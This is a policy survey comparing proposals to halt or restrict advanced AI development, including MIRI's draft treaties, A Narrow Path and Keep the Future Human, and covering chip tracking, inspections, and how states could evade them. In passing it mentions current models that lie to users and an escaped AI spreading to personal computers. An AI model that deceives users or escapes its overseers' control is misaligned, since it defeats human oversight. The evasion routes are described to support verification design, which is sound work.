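Researchers widely support using computing power as a first filter, revising the threshold as methods improve, and having outsiders audit developers' models, security and management. They disagree mainly about law and proof. Some want a binding treaty. Others think ratification would take too long while the United States, China and the European Union are pursuing different policies, and would rather strengthen existing organisations and voluntary standards. A framework convention is a compromise, in which governments first agree on general aims and then negotiate detailed protocols, as they did on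 climate change. Another scheme would certify countries instead of companies, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that a system is safe, whereas the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need proof of danger. He thinks present tests won't persuade them. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help a terrorist, but one that passes may not be able to either. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would settle the matter, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help.

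Scholefield and colleagues propose a binding treaty with a conditional pause. The safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test any model above it at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. If they found an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the member governments would have to stop development. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty should ideally cover military as well as civilian systems, and must include the United States and China to be effective.

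The treaty doesn't make clear what happens when the institutes can't tell whether a model's risk is acceptable. It says they "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it requires governments to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts it on the institutes. In many cases, they will be unable to determine either. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote Britain's institute as saying that its tests can't currently certify a system as safe. A pessimist would want development to stop whenever the institutes were unsure, while a company would expect to continue, so the treaty needs to specify which should happen.

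It also depends on governments trusting one another's testers. Security rules may let an institute closely examine only the models developed in its own country, so countries would have to accept one another's test results. The American government, for example, would have to accept a Chinese body's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did similar work between them.

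Scholefield and colleagues decided against exempting an international research institute. Under their treaty, a joint laboratory like MAGIC would face the same tests as a private company, and the same pause if it failed.

### MIRI's two designs

MIRI has published two draft agreements that propose different institutions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would establish an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) modeled on existing arms control bodies. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would instead create a coalition led by the United States and China.

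| | ISIA draft | Coalition draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | Fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the other countries help elect | The United States and China at first; others may join later |
| Decisions | Usually a majority vote | Both members must agree, and either can veto the technical staff |
| Countries outside the council | One vote each in a yearly conference that sets policy and the budget | May recommend changes, and may join debates by invitation |
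| Amending the treaty | No member country may object | The council alone, by consensus |
| Budget | All members pay, on a scale based on UN contributions | Council members pay |

In both drafts, the council appoints a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. The director-general runs the technical staff, who track chips, review training runs and decide which research falls under the ban. The secretariat does this work at ISIA, and the Coalition Technical Body does it for the coalition.

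The ISIA draft is fairer to small countries but harder on large ones. Eight members of a full council could outvote the United States or China on whether either had broken the treaty, which neither government is likely to accept easily. Scher and colleagues argue that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and that it will be easier to adapt if it needs the consent of fewer governments. Under their agreement, most countries would be bound by rules that two governments could rewrite without them.

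Scher and colleagues say that requiring both powers to agree protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. The director-general's emergency changes would lapse if either government refused to approve them, so a deadlock would favor whichever government wanted looser rules.

The coalition draft also lets an accused government vote on its own case. A government that suspects another of cheating must first ask for an explanation. The other side has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If that fails, the council can order closer monitoring, demand that the offender give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the council has two members and acts only by consensus, so if the United States accused China, China could block a finding. To get around this, the draft lets each power gather its own evidence and, as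 a last resort, act without waiting for the council. Deterrence therefore depends on what each government might do on its own, and the council serves as a place to negotiate.

Neither draft sets up a joint frontier laboratory. The technical staff would test models that others had trained within the limits, which requires testing facilities but not a research programme. Both drafts allow exceptions for particular large training runs. The ISIA draft requires two-thirds of the council to approve an exception, and the coalition draft lets either the United States or China block one. The list of permitted purposes is open-ended, so governments that wanted a joint laboratory might try to create one through these exceptions.

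Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored joint project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt.

### Whether anyone should continue

MAGIC and GUARD would let one authorised project continue advanced research, while MIRI's drafts would allow none. The plans from PauseAI, Aguirre and the Existential Risk Observatory would in principle let any developer that met their standards continue, so how much they permit depends on how hard those standards are to meet. PauseAI's plan would at first stop nearly as much as MIRI's, because nobody can now guarantee the safety of a system more powerful than GPT-4. The Observatory's plan would stop much less, because development would continue until the institutes objected.

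Some proposals combine these approaches. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes leaving low-risk AI alone, licensing riskier systems, confining very risky ones to an international laboratory, and forbidding the most dangerous until adequate safety measures exist.

The political argument for a joint laboratory is that it gives states a reason to join. Hausenloy and colleagues say that countries which would otherwise have no part in a race between a few companies would gain some influence and a share of the results. But countries could get much of this without a frontier laboratory. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scholefield and colleagues list joint research as a possible incentive, but think that sharing benefits and linking the treaty to trade are more promising. They cite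 a study that found treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had means of enforcement.

A stronger argument for a joint research project, made by Akash Wasil and others, is that it could attract technical people to the institutions that oversee an agreement. Somebody has to check companies' training code for forbidden methods, and a person who has never trained a large model may miss them. Those skills would otherwise fade during a halt of several decades. MIRI's technical staff would preserve some of them by reviewing medium-sized training runs and testing the results, but it's unclear how many of the best researchers would want that job.

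Supporters can also argue that if the hardest alignment problems appear only in systems more capable than today's, researchers can't study them directly while building such systems is banned. Scher and colleagues agree that these problems will probably appear only at high levels of ability, but they see this as a reason to wait, because by then humanity might be unable to recover from a failure. They also point out that developers haven't solved easier problems in existing models, which still lie to users. Researchers could make progress on those for years without a more powerful system.

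One objection to a joint international laboratory is that it would change who controlled an obedient superintelligence but might still leave control with only a handful of people. The choice of host country is also a problem, because a small neutral state could not defend the laboratory against a great power that wanted to seize it, and a great power would not be neutral.

The other objection is that the laboratory might itself build the dangerous AI it exists to prevent. Ending the race would remove the pressure to hurry, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI to human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Once the laboratory had staff, buildings and a budget, its managers would also find it hard to say that the work should stop.

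Better design could meet some of these objections. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list the laboratory separately from the agency that would set standards, the council that would make political decisions and the mechanism that would settle disputes, so the scientists would not have to judge their own work. Bilge's upper limit would keep even the authorised project from training ever-larger models. But better methods weaken any such limit, and researchers at an authorised laboratory would be developing those methods.

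## Verification, evasion and states that break the agreement

None of these institutions could enforce a limit without finding out who breaks it, and the United States and China will not take each other's word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, illustrates the problem with a scenario in which AI can do much of AI research by the late 2020s, a frightening incident persuades governments to restrict new training runs, and each side still needs proof that the other is complying. MIRI has published the most detailed verification plan, which makes it the easiest to follow from start to finish.

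### Finding the chips

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. The country would hand over a register of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a government could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

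Big clusters are easy to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs a very large building and electricity supply, and the press has often already reported on it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

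For the small clusters, governments would have to rely on domestic police work, such as compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. That should work where the government wants to find the chips, but it is much less reassuring where the government is hiding them.

Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The drafters object to tracking only new chips, which would be simpler and will soon outnumber the old ones, because there could still be enough old chips for a secret project even when they are a minority of the world's supply.

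Chips could also help to reveal their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai. Delaying the reply could make the chip look further away, but not nearer. The method doesn't show what a chip is doing. Nvidia says its chips can already collect the data, and researchers think the software update might cost less than a million dollars, but Nvidia has declined to endorse an American bill on the subject.

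### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would therefore need to work inside the declared data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors would rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results matched.

Inspectors could also change the hardware. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, at least with the methods of 2025. If slow cables connect the chips, people can still use existing models but can't easily train new ones. If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

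The drafters cite the IAEA as a precedent, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The IAEA's job is easier in one respect, because a camera can show whether someone has moved a container of uranium but not what a chip is calculating. Military sites would be even harder to monitor. The draft would allow fewer foreign inspectors there and more automatic checks. Armed forces may accept no other terms, but a secret project would probably be at a military site.

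Checking how people use existing models is harder than checking for new training. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that this difficulty mattered little. But OpenAI's models now do part of its research, so inspectors would have to distinguish a chatbot that is helping a customer from one that is helping to design its successor, possibly on the same chips.

A cheat might also avoid declared sites by linking many small ones. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach MIRI's training limit, but 1,600 of them, split across a hundred sites, would need about a week if they lost no efficiency. At about $30,000 a chip, they would cost $48 million. The draft forbids this because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector would have to notice that a hundred small, legal-looking sites were connected. Slow connections would waste a lot of the computing power,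 and how much depends on research still under way. MIRI thought the threat serious enough to present a separate paper on it, with countermeasures, in July 2026.

For suspected hidden sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. This is a sensible precaution, since sixteen H100s fit into two servers. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The council must agree unanimously to each one, however, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The other side would then have to rely on its satellites and spies, which both governments would promise not to obstruct.

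Whistleblowers could also expose violations. The draft would void secrecy contracts that prevent people from reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. The drafters also considered cash rewards, but noted that governments may see them as paying citizens to defect. Testimony would matter more for research, which is harder to monitor than chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, surveyed ways of checking a research ban and concluded that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

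### Watching the chip factories

All this would fail if new chips went unregistered. Monitoring would start at the factory and follow each chip through testing and assembly to its data centre. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The AI chip industry is unusually easy to monitor because two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, and probably only two or three plants support the manufacturing process behind most of these chips. MIRI estimates in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to its book, that even an advanced country would need more than ten years to copy the whole supply chain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is an exception because it already makes some notable AI chips.

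Most of the relevant chip factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which could hardly sign a treaty led by Beijing. The drafters point out that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed for the Existential Risk Observatory would use many of the same checks. A forum post announcing it, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, lists customs and financial data, remote monitoring of data centres and their energy use, and routine or surprise inspections. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use. Tracking hardware built into chips would come later, if research makes it possible.

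Aguirre's caps would be harder to check because *Keep the Future Human* counts every earlier computation that could have changed a model's output. An inspector would need records from the data centre that ran the model and from other companies, possibly in other countries.

### How ready the measures are

In the summer of 2025, Barnett and colleagues listed 35 measures for halting or restricting dangerous AI and graded how ready the technology for each was. They rated 15 high, meaning that no technological hurdle remained; 12 medium, meaning that real use would take significant effort; and 8 low, meaning that there was no working prototype. The table leaves out the measures for restricting research.

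| Task | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Gathering chips in declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Watching factories | Spotting new factories; confirming that one has shut | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Monitoring computing | Setting compute thresholds; monitoring whole data centres | Deciding which data centres to monitor; chips that can run AI but not train it | Monitoring through controls in the chips or through software; monitoring home computers |
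| Other oversight | Outside tests of models; spies; whistleblowers | Auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
| Stopping the spread of models | Limiting open releases | Protecting models and methods from theft | Models that work only on certain hardware or that nobody can retrain |

Barnett and colleagues then judged which measures five plans would need. Three were *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan for deterrence between rival states. They devised the other two themselves, Last-minute Wake-up and Chip Production Moratorium. The moratorium would stop the making of new AI chips worldwide. Rivals could check it without entering one another's data centres, since chip factories are too large and expensive to hide easily. One country might even impose it alone as a last resort. The moratorium's value depends on starting before the world has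 too many chips.

All five plans need substantial control over computing, whether by tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting factories. Most also need to protect models from theft, which was graded only medium, and most rely on something graded low. Barnett and colleagues single out controls built into chips as technology that governments must develop before they need it. Aguirre's plan depends most on these controls, because he would enforce his caps mainly through hardware. *A Narrow Path* also calls for them, alongside licences and shutdown procedures at cloud companies.

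The three graders were MIRI staff who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, which relies at first on inspectors in data centres, a measure they graded high. The groups behind the other plans may not have accepted the assessment. Barnett and colleagues call it preliminary, and at least one of their low grades may already be out of date, given the location method that Transformer describes. Even so, the grades fit what the treaty's drafters found elsewhere. The drafters cite an estimate that secure controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and had seen no significant progress since that estimate appeared in 2024. Fitting the controls to existing chips might take another year or two.

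### Testing *A Narrow Path* against Chinese politics

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to look for weak points in *A Narrow Path*. One entrant, who had lived through the early years of China's campaign against air pollution, asked whether the plan's Phase 0 would work in China and found four problems.

Phase 0 needs national regulators that are independent of politics. The entrant argued that in a one-party state, central officials, local officials and well-connected companies can all pressure a regulator. The entrant cited China's failed attempts to regulate electricity independently in the early 2000s and the halting of Ant Group's share sale in 2020. The two bodies that enforce China's AI rules already do so unevenly, in bursts that follow the Party's priorities. A regulator might begin by overlooking one under-reported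 training run and end up shielding a laboratory that was close to superintelligence.

The remedy was to ask for competence and openness to outside checks instead of independence. The entrant's model was China's civil nuclear industry, where two Chinese bodies inside Party-led ministries work alongside IAEA inspectors, by most accounts successfully. This is a good precedent for admitting foreign experts, but a weaker one for detecting cheating. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civil sites to open to the IAEA, so the agency does not try to establish that China has no secret weapons programme. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need to establish that a country has no secret AI programme.

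The second problem was local government. Beijing sets the rules but local officials apply them, and their careers depend on growth, investment and prestige. During the air pollution campaign, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials could similarly help a prestigious AI company evade its safety assessments. The entrant suggested offering local authorities equipment and training, which would also let an international body monitor them without causing offense, and giving the central government and the Party a larger role. The entrant wasn't sure the second idea was wise, because it moves even further from independent regulation.

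Third, laboratories might exploit loopholes even under an honest regulator. In the entrant's scenario, a company trains several models below the licensing threshold on grey-market chips, passes an audit that relies on its own paperwork, and then merges them into a much more capable one. Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 already perform nearly as well as larger Western ones with far less computing, so a threshold would become less effective over time. Companies could save copies of a model during training for inspectors to check, and chipmakers could build in logging, but both would require Chinese firms and officials to cooperate. The entrant thought the Party committees inside many firms could put some pressure on them to cooperate, if the Party cared about the result.

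The fourth problem is the hardest to fix with better rules. While China depends on foreign chips, it would lose access to them by leaving a treaty. Once it can make enough good chips of its own, it would lose much less by leaving and might gain a lead in AI. The United States, which already controls the leading designs, faces that temptation now. If either government began openly supporting a laboratory that skirted the treaty's rules, the other would probably do the same. *A Narrow Path* deals with defecting states in Phase 1. The entrant considered this too late, because states weigh these incentives before they sign.

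The proposed incentives included prestigious roles in GUARD, access to markets and to advanced chips with safety controls, and a promise to share the wealth from any safe AGI. Those who left would face sanctions. The entrant warned against assuming that a treaty with China is impossible, and thought the United States and its leading companies might be the bigger obstacle at the time. A centralised state could even impose safety rules more quickly once its leaders wanted them.

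Giftson's entry, which did not concentrate on China, reached a similar conclusion, that Phase 0 gives states too little reason to join, and the reviewer picked out the same gap, according to Longterm Wiki. Giftson also thought the licensing scheme was unfair and unprepared for rare disasters, and wanted oversight to begin at the factories that make the chips. These entries were written quickly for a competition, but Bilge and Kasten, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, gave feedback on the China analysis, so ControlAI heard its criticism directly.

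MIRI's plan is less vulnerable to the first two problems, because foreign inspectors and spies would check a country's chips whether or not its own regulator was honest. The plan does little about the fourth problem, because a China with its own supply chain would stay in the agreement only if it wanted to.

### States that refuse, cheat or leave

Even a few holdouts could undo a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

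The other plans propose milder measures, in less detail. MAGIC's members would police one another, Scholefield and colleagues would link their treaty to trade so that cheating carries an economic cost, and *A Narrow Path* relies on its Phase 1 institutions. Aguirre would build part of the enforcement into the hardware, which is attractive if it works, because the chips would block illegal jobs even if their government acted in bad faith.

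MIRI's coalition would begin by controlling access to AI chips. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, while other countries would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them, giving those countries a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries under inspection, though the drafters say the coalition could ban that too.

The United States has begun to restrict rented computing power on its own. A federal rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it, and any halt would have to deal with this problem too. But the rule restrains only China and gives it another reason to make its own chips, which would make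 a later treaty easier to leave.

If a country broke MIRI's agreement or tried to build superintelligence outside it, members would normally start with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the government, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

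The drafters cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, discovered in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Both cases involved a country without nuclear weapons. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, or China an American one, the attacker could place very little trust in the promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but either power could veto a finding against itself. Force may deter a smaller state, but it can't make the two leading members comply.

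The agreement would also make leaving difficult. A country would have to give a year's notice and, before it left, give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the drafters admit that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create. They mention stronger barriers, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. The kill switches would solve the problem of countries withdrawing, but would also give each side a weapon against the other's economy.

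Barnett and colleagues think an escaped AI system would be fairly simple to shut down if it ran only in data centres. If it had spread to personal computers, they don't know whether anyone could stop it. Their ideas for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.

### Starting in stages

No government would accept all of MIRI's terms at once, so Scher and colleagues propose starting in stages. States would first share information and build confidence, then add stricter limits as political will grew, much as arms control developed in the past. Some early steps would require little of governments, such as setting up a hotline between Washington and Beijing, sharing the locations of large data centres, and testing verification with satellite images. Governments could also avoid building secret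 data centres, because these would make later inspections much harder.

MIRI has not been consistent about smaller steps. A note to the earlier draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against steps that merely keep open the option of a halt, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". The staged plan is more practical, but its stages need deadlines. Another of MIRI's 2026 papers warns that states may lose the option of governing AI if they wait too long. A government could spend years on hotlines while the number of chips it would have to find kept growing.

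### Deterrence without a general halt

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, relies on the threat of sabotage instead of the limits proposed in the other plans. They expect great powers to deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would hold back from building AI that would let it dominate the others, because it would know a rival could sabotage the project. They recommend stating in advance how a confrontation would escalate, making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities. To keep AI from terrorists, they would track chips and protect models from theft.

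This plan is the easiest to begin because nobody would have to sign a treaty or stop ordinary AI development. MIRI's coalition would also use sabotage, but only to enforce limits that everyone had agreed on, so a state would know when it had crossed one. Without such limits, each government has to guess what its rival will consider intolerable, and a rival may mistakenly attack a harmless project.

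For a pessimist, the worse problem is that deterrence works against one state that races ahead of the others. If all of them advance at about the same speed, none may ever look threatening enough to sabotage, and they could all build an AI that nobody controls. The threat of sabotage also works best against large, visible data centres, and would weaken as better methods let people train powerful systems with fewer chips in more places.

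## What would end the halt and what would come after it

The plans differ on when governments that stop building more capable AI could start again. Some would end the halt after a set number of years, and others once enough is known, testers approve or a vote passes. For several of them, it's hard to say how anyone would know that the condition had been met.

*A Narrow Path* calls for barriers that should hold for 20 years, but they would not expire at that point. In Miotti's Future of Life Institute interview, the host suggested that nobody should develop superintelligence for as long as it takes to understand and align it, and that the 20 years mainly gives people something to rally around. Miotti agreed. He also thought that governments working at speed could build the new institutions and the science in less time. Ending the halt therefore depends on the science, which the paper leaves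 to Phase 2.

PauseAI wants its pause to last "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep such systems under democratic control. It is unclear whether a company's published safety argument would meet the first condition if half the field accepted it. Elsewhere in the proposal, the group asks for a guarantee, which is a much stricter standard. It would also forbid anyone to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities. Any superintelligence would have some, however well it behaved, so read literally, the proposal would let people train a safe superintelligence but not deploy it. The group probably didn't intend that, though it does accept that the pause may have to be permanent.

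Under the Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the safety institutes that start a pause would presumably also end it. They would have less evidence for ending it than for starting it, because once training stops there is no new model to examine. They would have to judge a design on paper or permit a guarded trial. Barten's suggested limit, a 0.002% chance per year of losing control, makes that judgement harder. It amounts to one accident in 50,000 years, which nobody could confirm by watching a system behave well for a while. Nuclear engineers calculate such numbers from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI researchers have no comparable theory to calculate from.

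### Phase 2 and a science of intelligence

Phase 2 is a plan to create that theory. Miotti starts from the problem that nobody can yet predict what a finished model will be able to do from the amount of computing power and data used to train it. Developers can't use the scaling laws to predict when a model will write code as well as a given human, or start to change people's minds. Miotti explains that researchers found these laws by observing results, whereas a law in physics follows from a theory that also covers cases nobody has tried.

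Measurement, or metrology, comes first. Most AI benchmarks are lists of questions, often multiple choice. Developers train their models to do well on them, sometimes using the test questions themselves, until every model scores near the top and someone writes a harder list. Miotti objects that harder questions only rank one AI against another. He would measure how remote workers perform a set of real tasks, give an AI the same tasks and note where it fails. A minister could then learn that a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job, which is more useful than knowing that it scores two points higher than a rival.

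With a good measure, researchers could look for the theory. If they could use it to predict the level of ability at which an AI could overpower people, Miotti would set the legal limit some way below that level, as an engineer designs a bridge to hold more than its heaviest expected load. Regulators could then state Phase 0's limit as a number for general ability itself, instead of using computing power as a stand-in.

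The interviewer doubted that technology develops in this order, since people built steam engines, some of which failed, and improved them long before anyone had a grand theory of how they worked. Miotti replied that people can learn from a factory that explodes, but that a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn. He preferred the example of the first atomic bomb, whose makers tried to calculate beforehand whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and could attempt this only because they had a theory. Even with a theory, the designers of the 1954 American test Castle Bravo misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and the bomb yielded about 15 megatons when they expected about six. A limit based on a young science of intelligence would need a margin wide enough for errors of that kind.

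The remaining part of Phase 2 is AI that is safe by design. Engineers would write an exact specification of what a system must and must not do, then prove that the system complies. According to Miotti, the makers of some military helicopter and nuclear software already work this way. The method is slow and expensive, so he would begin with core components and with proofs that hold under stated assumptions, such as that the AI has a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access. He hoped that narrow AI systems would help find the proofs. That hope has held up well, since AI settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026 with proofs that a computer could check. Writing the specification is harder, because nobody has defined "no serious harm" as exactly as a programmer can define a sorted list.

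An outsider could test Phase 2's success more easily than PauseAI's or the Observatory's condition. Before each permitted training run, researchers could publish what they expected the model to be able to do, and a regulator could compare the forecast with the result. Years of accurate forecasts would be good evidence that the science worked, at least for systems similar to those already built. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI are less sure what to look for. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they liken today's AI to alchemy and argue that a chemistry of AI is possible, but write that people can only guess what it would look like.

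Phase 2 ends in what the team calls transformative AI, not superintelligence. The team would use the science to build tools that could automate most work while people stay in control. Miotti imagines something like AlphaFold for most of chemistry and biology, with the riskiest research confined to GUARD. Such a tool would not take over on its own, but somebody could use it to design a pathogen, and its owner would have enormous economic and military power. Miotti considers both problems unsolved, along with the question of which jobs, such as political leadership, people should refuse to automate.

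### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture tried to build AI of this kind without waiting for governments. In February 2023, Leahy and Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation" in an online post, calling the idea naive in the title. They wanted AI systems that do a task the way a person would. A chess program built this way would weigh plans and threats as a human player does, and would be good at chess for reasons a human player could follow. It would emulate the steps of human reasoning, which does not require copying a brain.

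In practice, that means breaking a large task into small steps and letting people inspect each step's inputs and outputs. To judge whether a drug trial supports its conclusion, for example, a system would extract the number of patients in one step, redo the arithmetic in another, and compare the doses in a third. Ordinary code could do the arithmetic, and a language model would do only the parts that need one. If the verdict were wrong, a reviewer could find the step that failed. Leahy and Alfour also hoped that a system built from human-like steps would have roughly human limits, which its makers would know before they switched it on.

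Such a system seems more likely to be understandable to people than to stay within human limits. Even if it takes only human-like steps, it may take them thousands of times faster than a person, without sleep and in many copies, and reach results that no person could. The language models inside it would also remain opaque, so a reviewer could check each answer but not how the model arrived at it.

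The programme became more modest over time. Conjecture's early products included Verbalize, a transcription tool that had little to do with emulating human thought. In its roadmap for 2025, the company described its work largely as a better way to engineer software that contains AI. When the project ended in 2026, Conjecture had not shown the public a general system that matched the 2023 description. The idea has lasted, and it reappears in the "bounded" systems of *A Narrow Path*.

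This is weak evidence that cognitive emulation can't work, because a small company was competing with laboratories that could simply train a bigger network. Miotti's MAGIC proposal had predicted that safer designs would lose such a contest. A halt would remove the competition, but a government that relied on cognitive emulation to end the halt would be using a method that nobody has shown to work for general AI.

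### Tool AI as a place to stay

Aguirre wants limits on computing partly because they would favour designs like Conjecture's. He describes systems that combine AI components with ordinary software in ways people can follow. Each component would stay well short of AGI, and only the whole system would be both general and highly capable. He admits that this takes more engineering than training one huge network, but argues that a cap on computing would make the transparent approach practical too.

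Aguirre would have people build Tool AI instead of AGI, and he would be content for humanity to stop there for a long time. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Tool AI may have one or two of these properties but not all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold is also narrow, and training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Aguirre would also accept a system that answers difficult questions on any subject but can't act, though he would regulate it more strictly. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

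Aguirre also gives an economic reason for stopping short of AGI. He cites modelling by Anton Korinek and others in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it can do nearly everything. In that model, tools that leave some of the work to people would keep wages rising. Aguirre still expects many people to lose their jobs, and thinks governments would probably need to give everyone a basic income or a share of assets.

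Aguirre concedes that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Making a system much better in one respect tends to improve it in the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. By 2026, developers had turned their strongest models into agents. Some of these may already have all three properties in Aguirre's sense, in which case his gate would close only after people had begun using such systems every day. When he asks whether society could manage powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe".

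Aguirre describes how the halt would end more precisely than most. The international agency could raise the caps once developers offered safety guarantees at the level of mathematical proof. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure with a reason to believe it. Humanity as a whole would then decide whether to build a controllable AGI, or even to let machines run the world if people became convinced that the machines would do it better and treat them well. Experts could check the guarantee, but they couldn't check whether humanity had made the decision, because Aguirre doesn't say who would count as having taken part or how much agreement would be enough.

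### Whether MIRI's halt has an exit

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest some conditions that might show this:

- researchers have a record, over years, of solving alignment problems
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
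- the world has a single monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI hopes that people will use the halt to make progress on alignment, partly by enhancing human intelligence.

The condition about a research record is hard to reconcile with MIRI's other arguments. If the hardest alignment problems appear only at dangerous levels of ability, as Scher and colleagues expect, ten years of success with weaker systems would not show that the methods work on stronger ones. Someone who doubts MIRI's case might consider the condition met quite early, while someone who fully accepts it might never do so.

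Supporters of slower but continuing AI development therefore object that MIRI's plan has no way to end the halt. A defender replied that an international body with the power to change the rules would provide one. Once researchers start producing credible safety cases, that body can judge them with better information than anyone has now. If a government's safety researchers needed more computing for an experiment, they could ask the body, which could have independent experts check the request.

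The draft supports much of this reply. It lets the United States and China amend the agreement together, and it requires them to hold a review conference every three years and invite all the other members. But Article I forbids developing superintelligence by any means, so lifting the halt completely would take an amendment, which either government could refuse. Inspectors would test models trained within the limits, mainly to learn whether the limits had become too loose. None of the draft's procedures tests whether anyone has solved alignment.

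MIRI's plan does give a body the power to end the halt, as its defender says, but the critics are right that it offers that body little help in deciding. One critic also made an objection that is harder to answer. If the body did start approving more powerful AI under safety cases, the critic argued, the world would be following the critics' plan anyway, after a ban on AI research had for years slowed the safety research that needs capable models.

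### Plan A

The critics' plan, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. It came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an uncontrolled race ends in extinction or oligarchy. The new scenario is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the plan amounts to an arms control deal.

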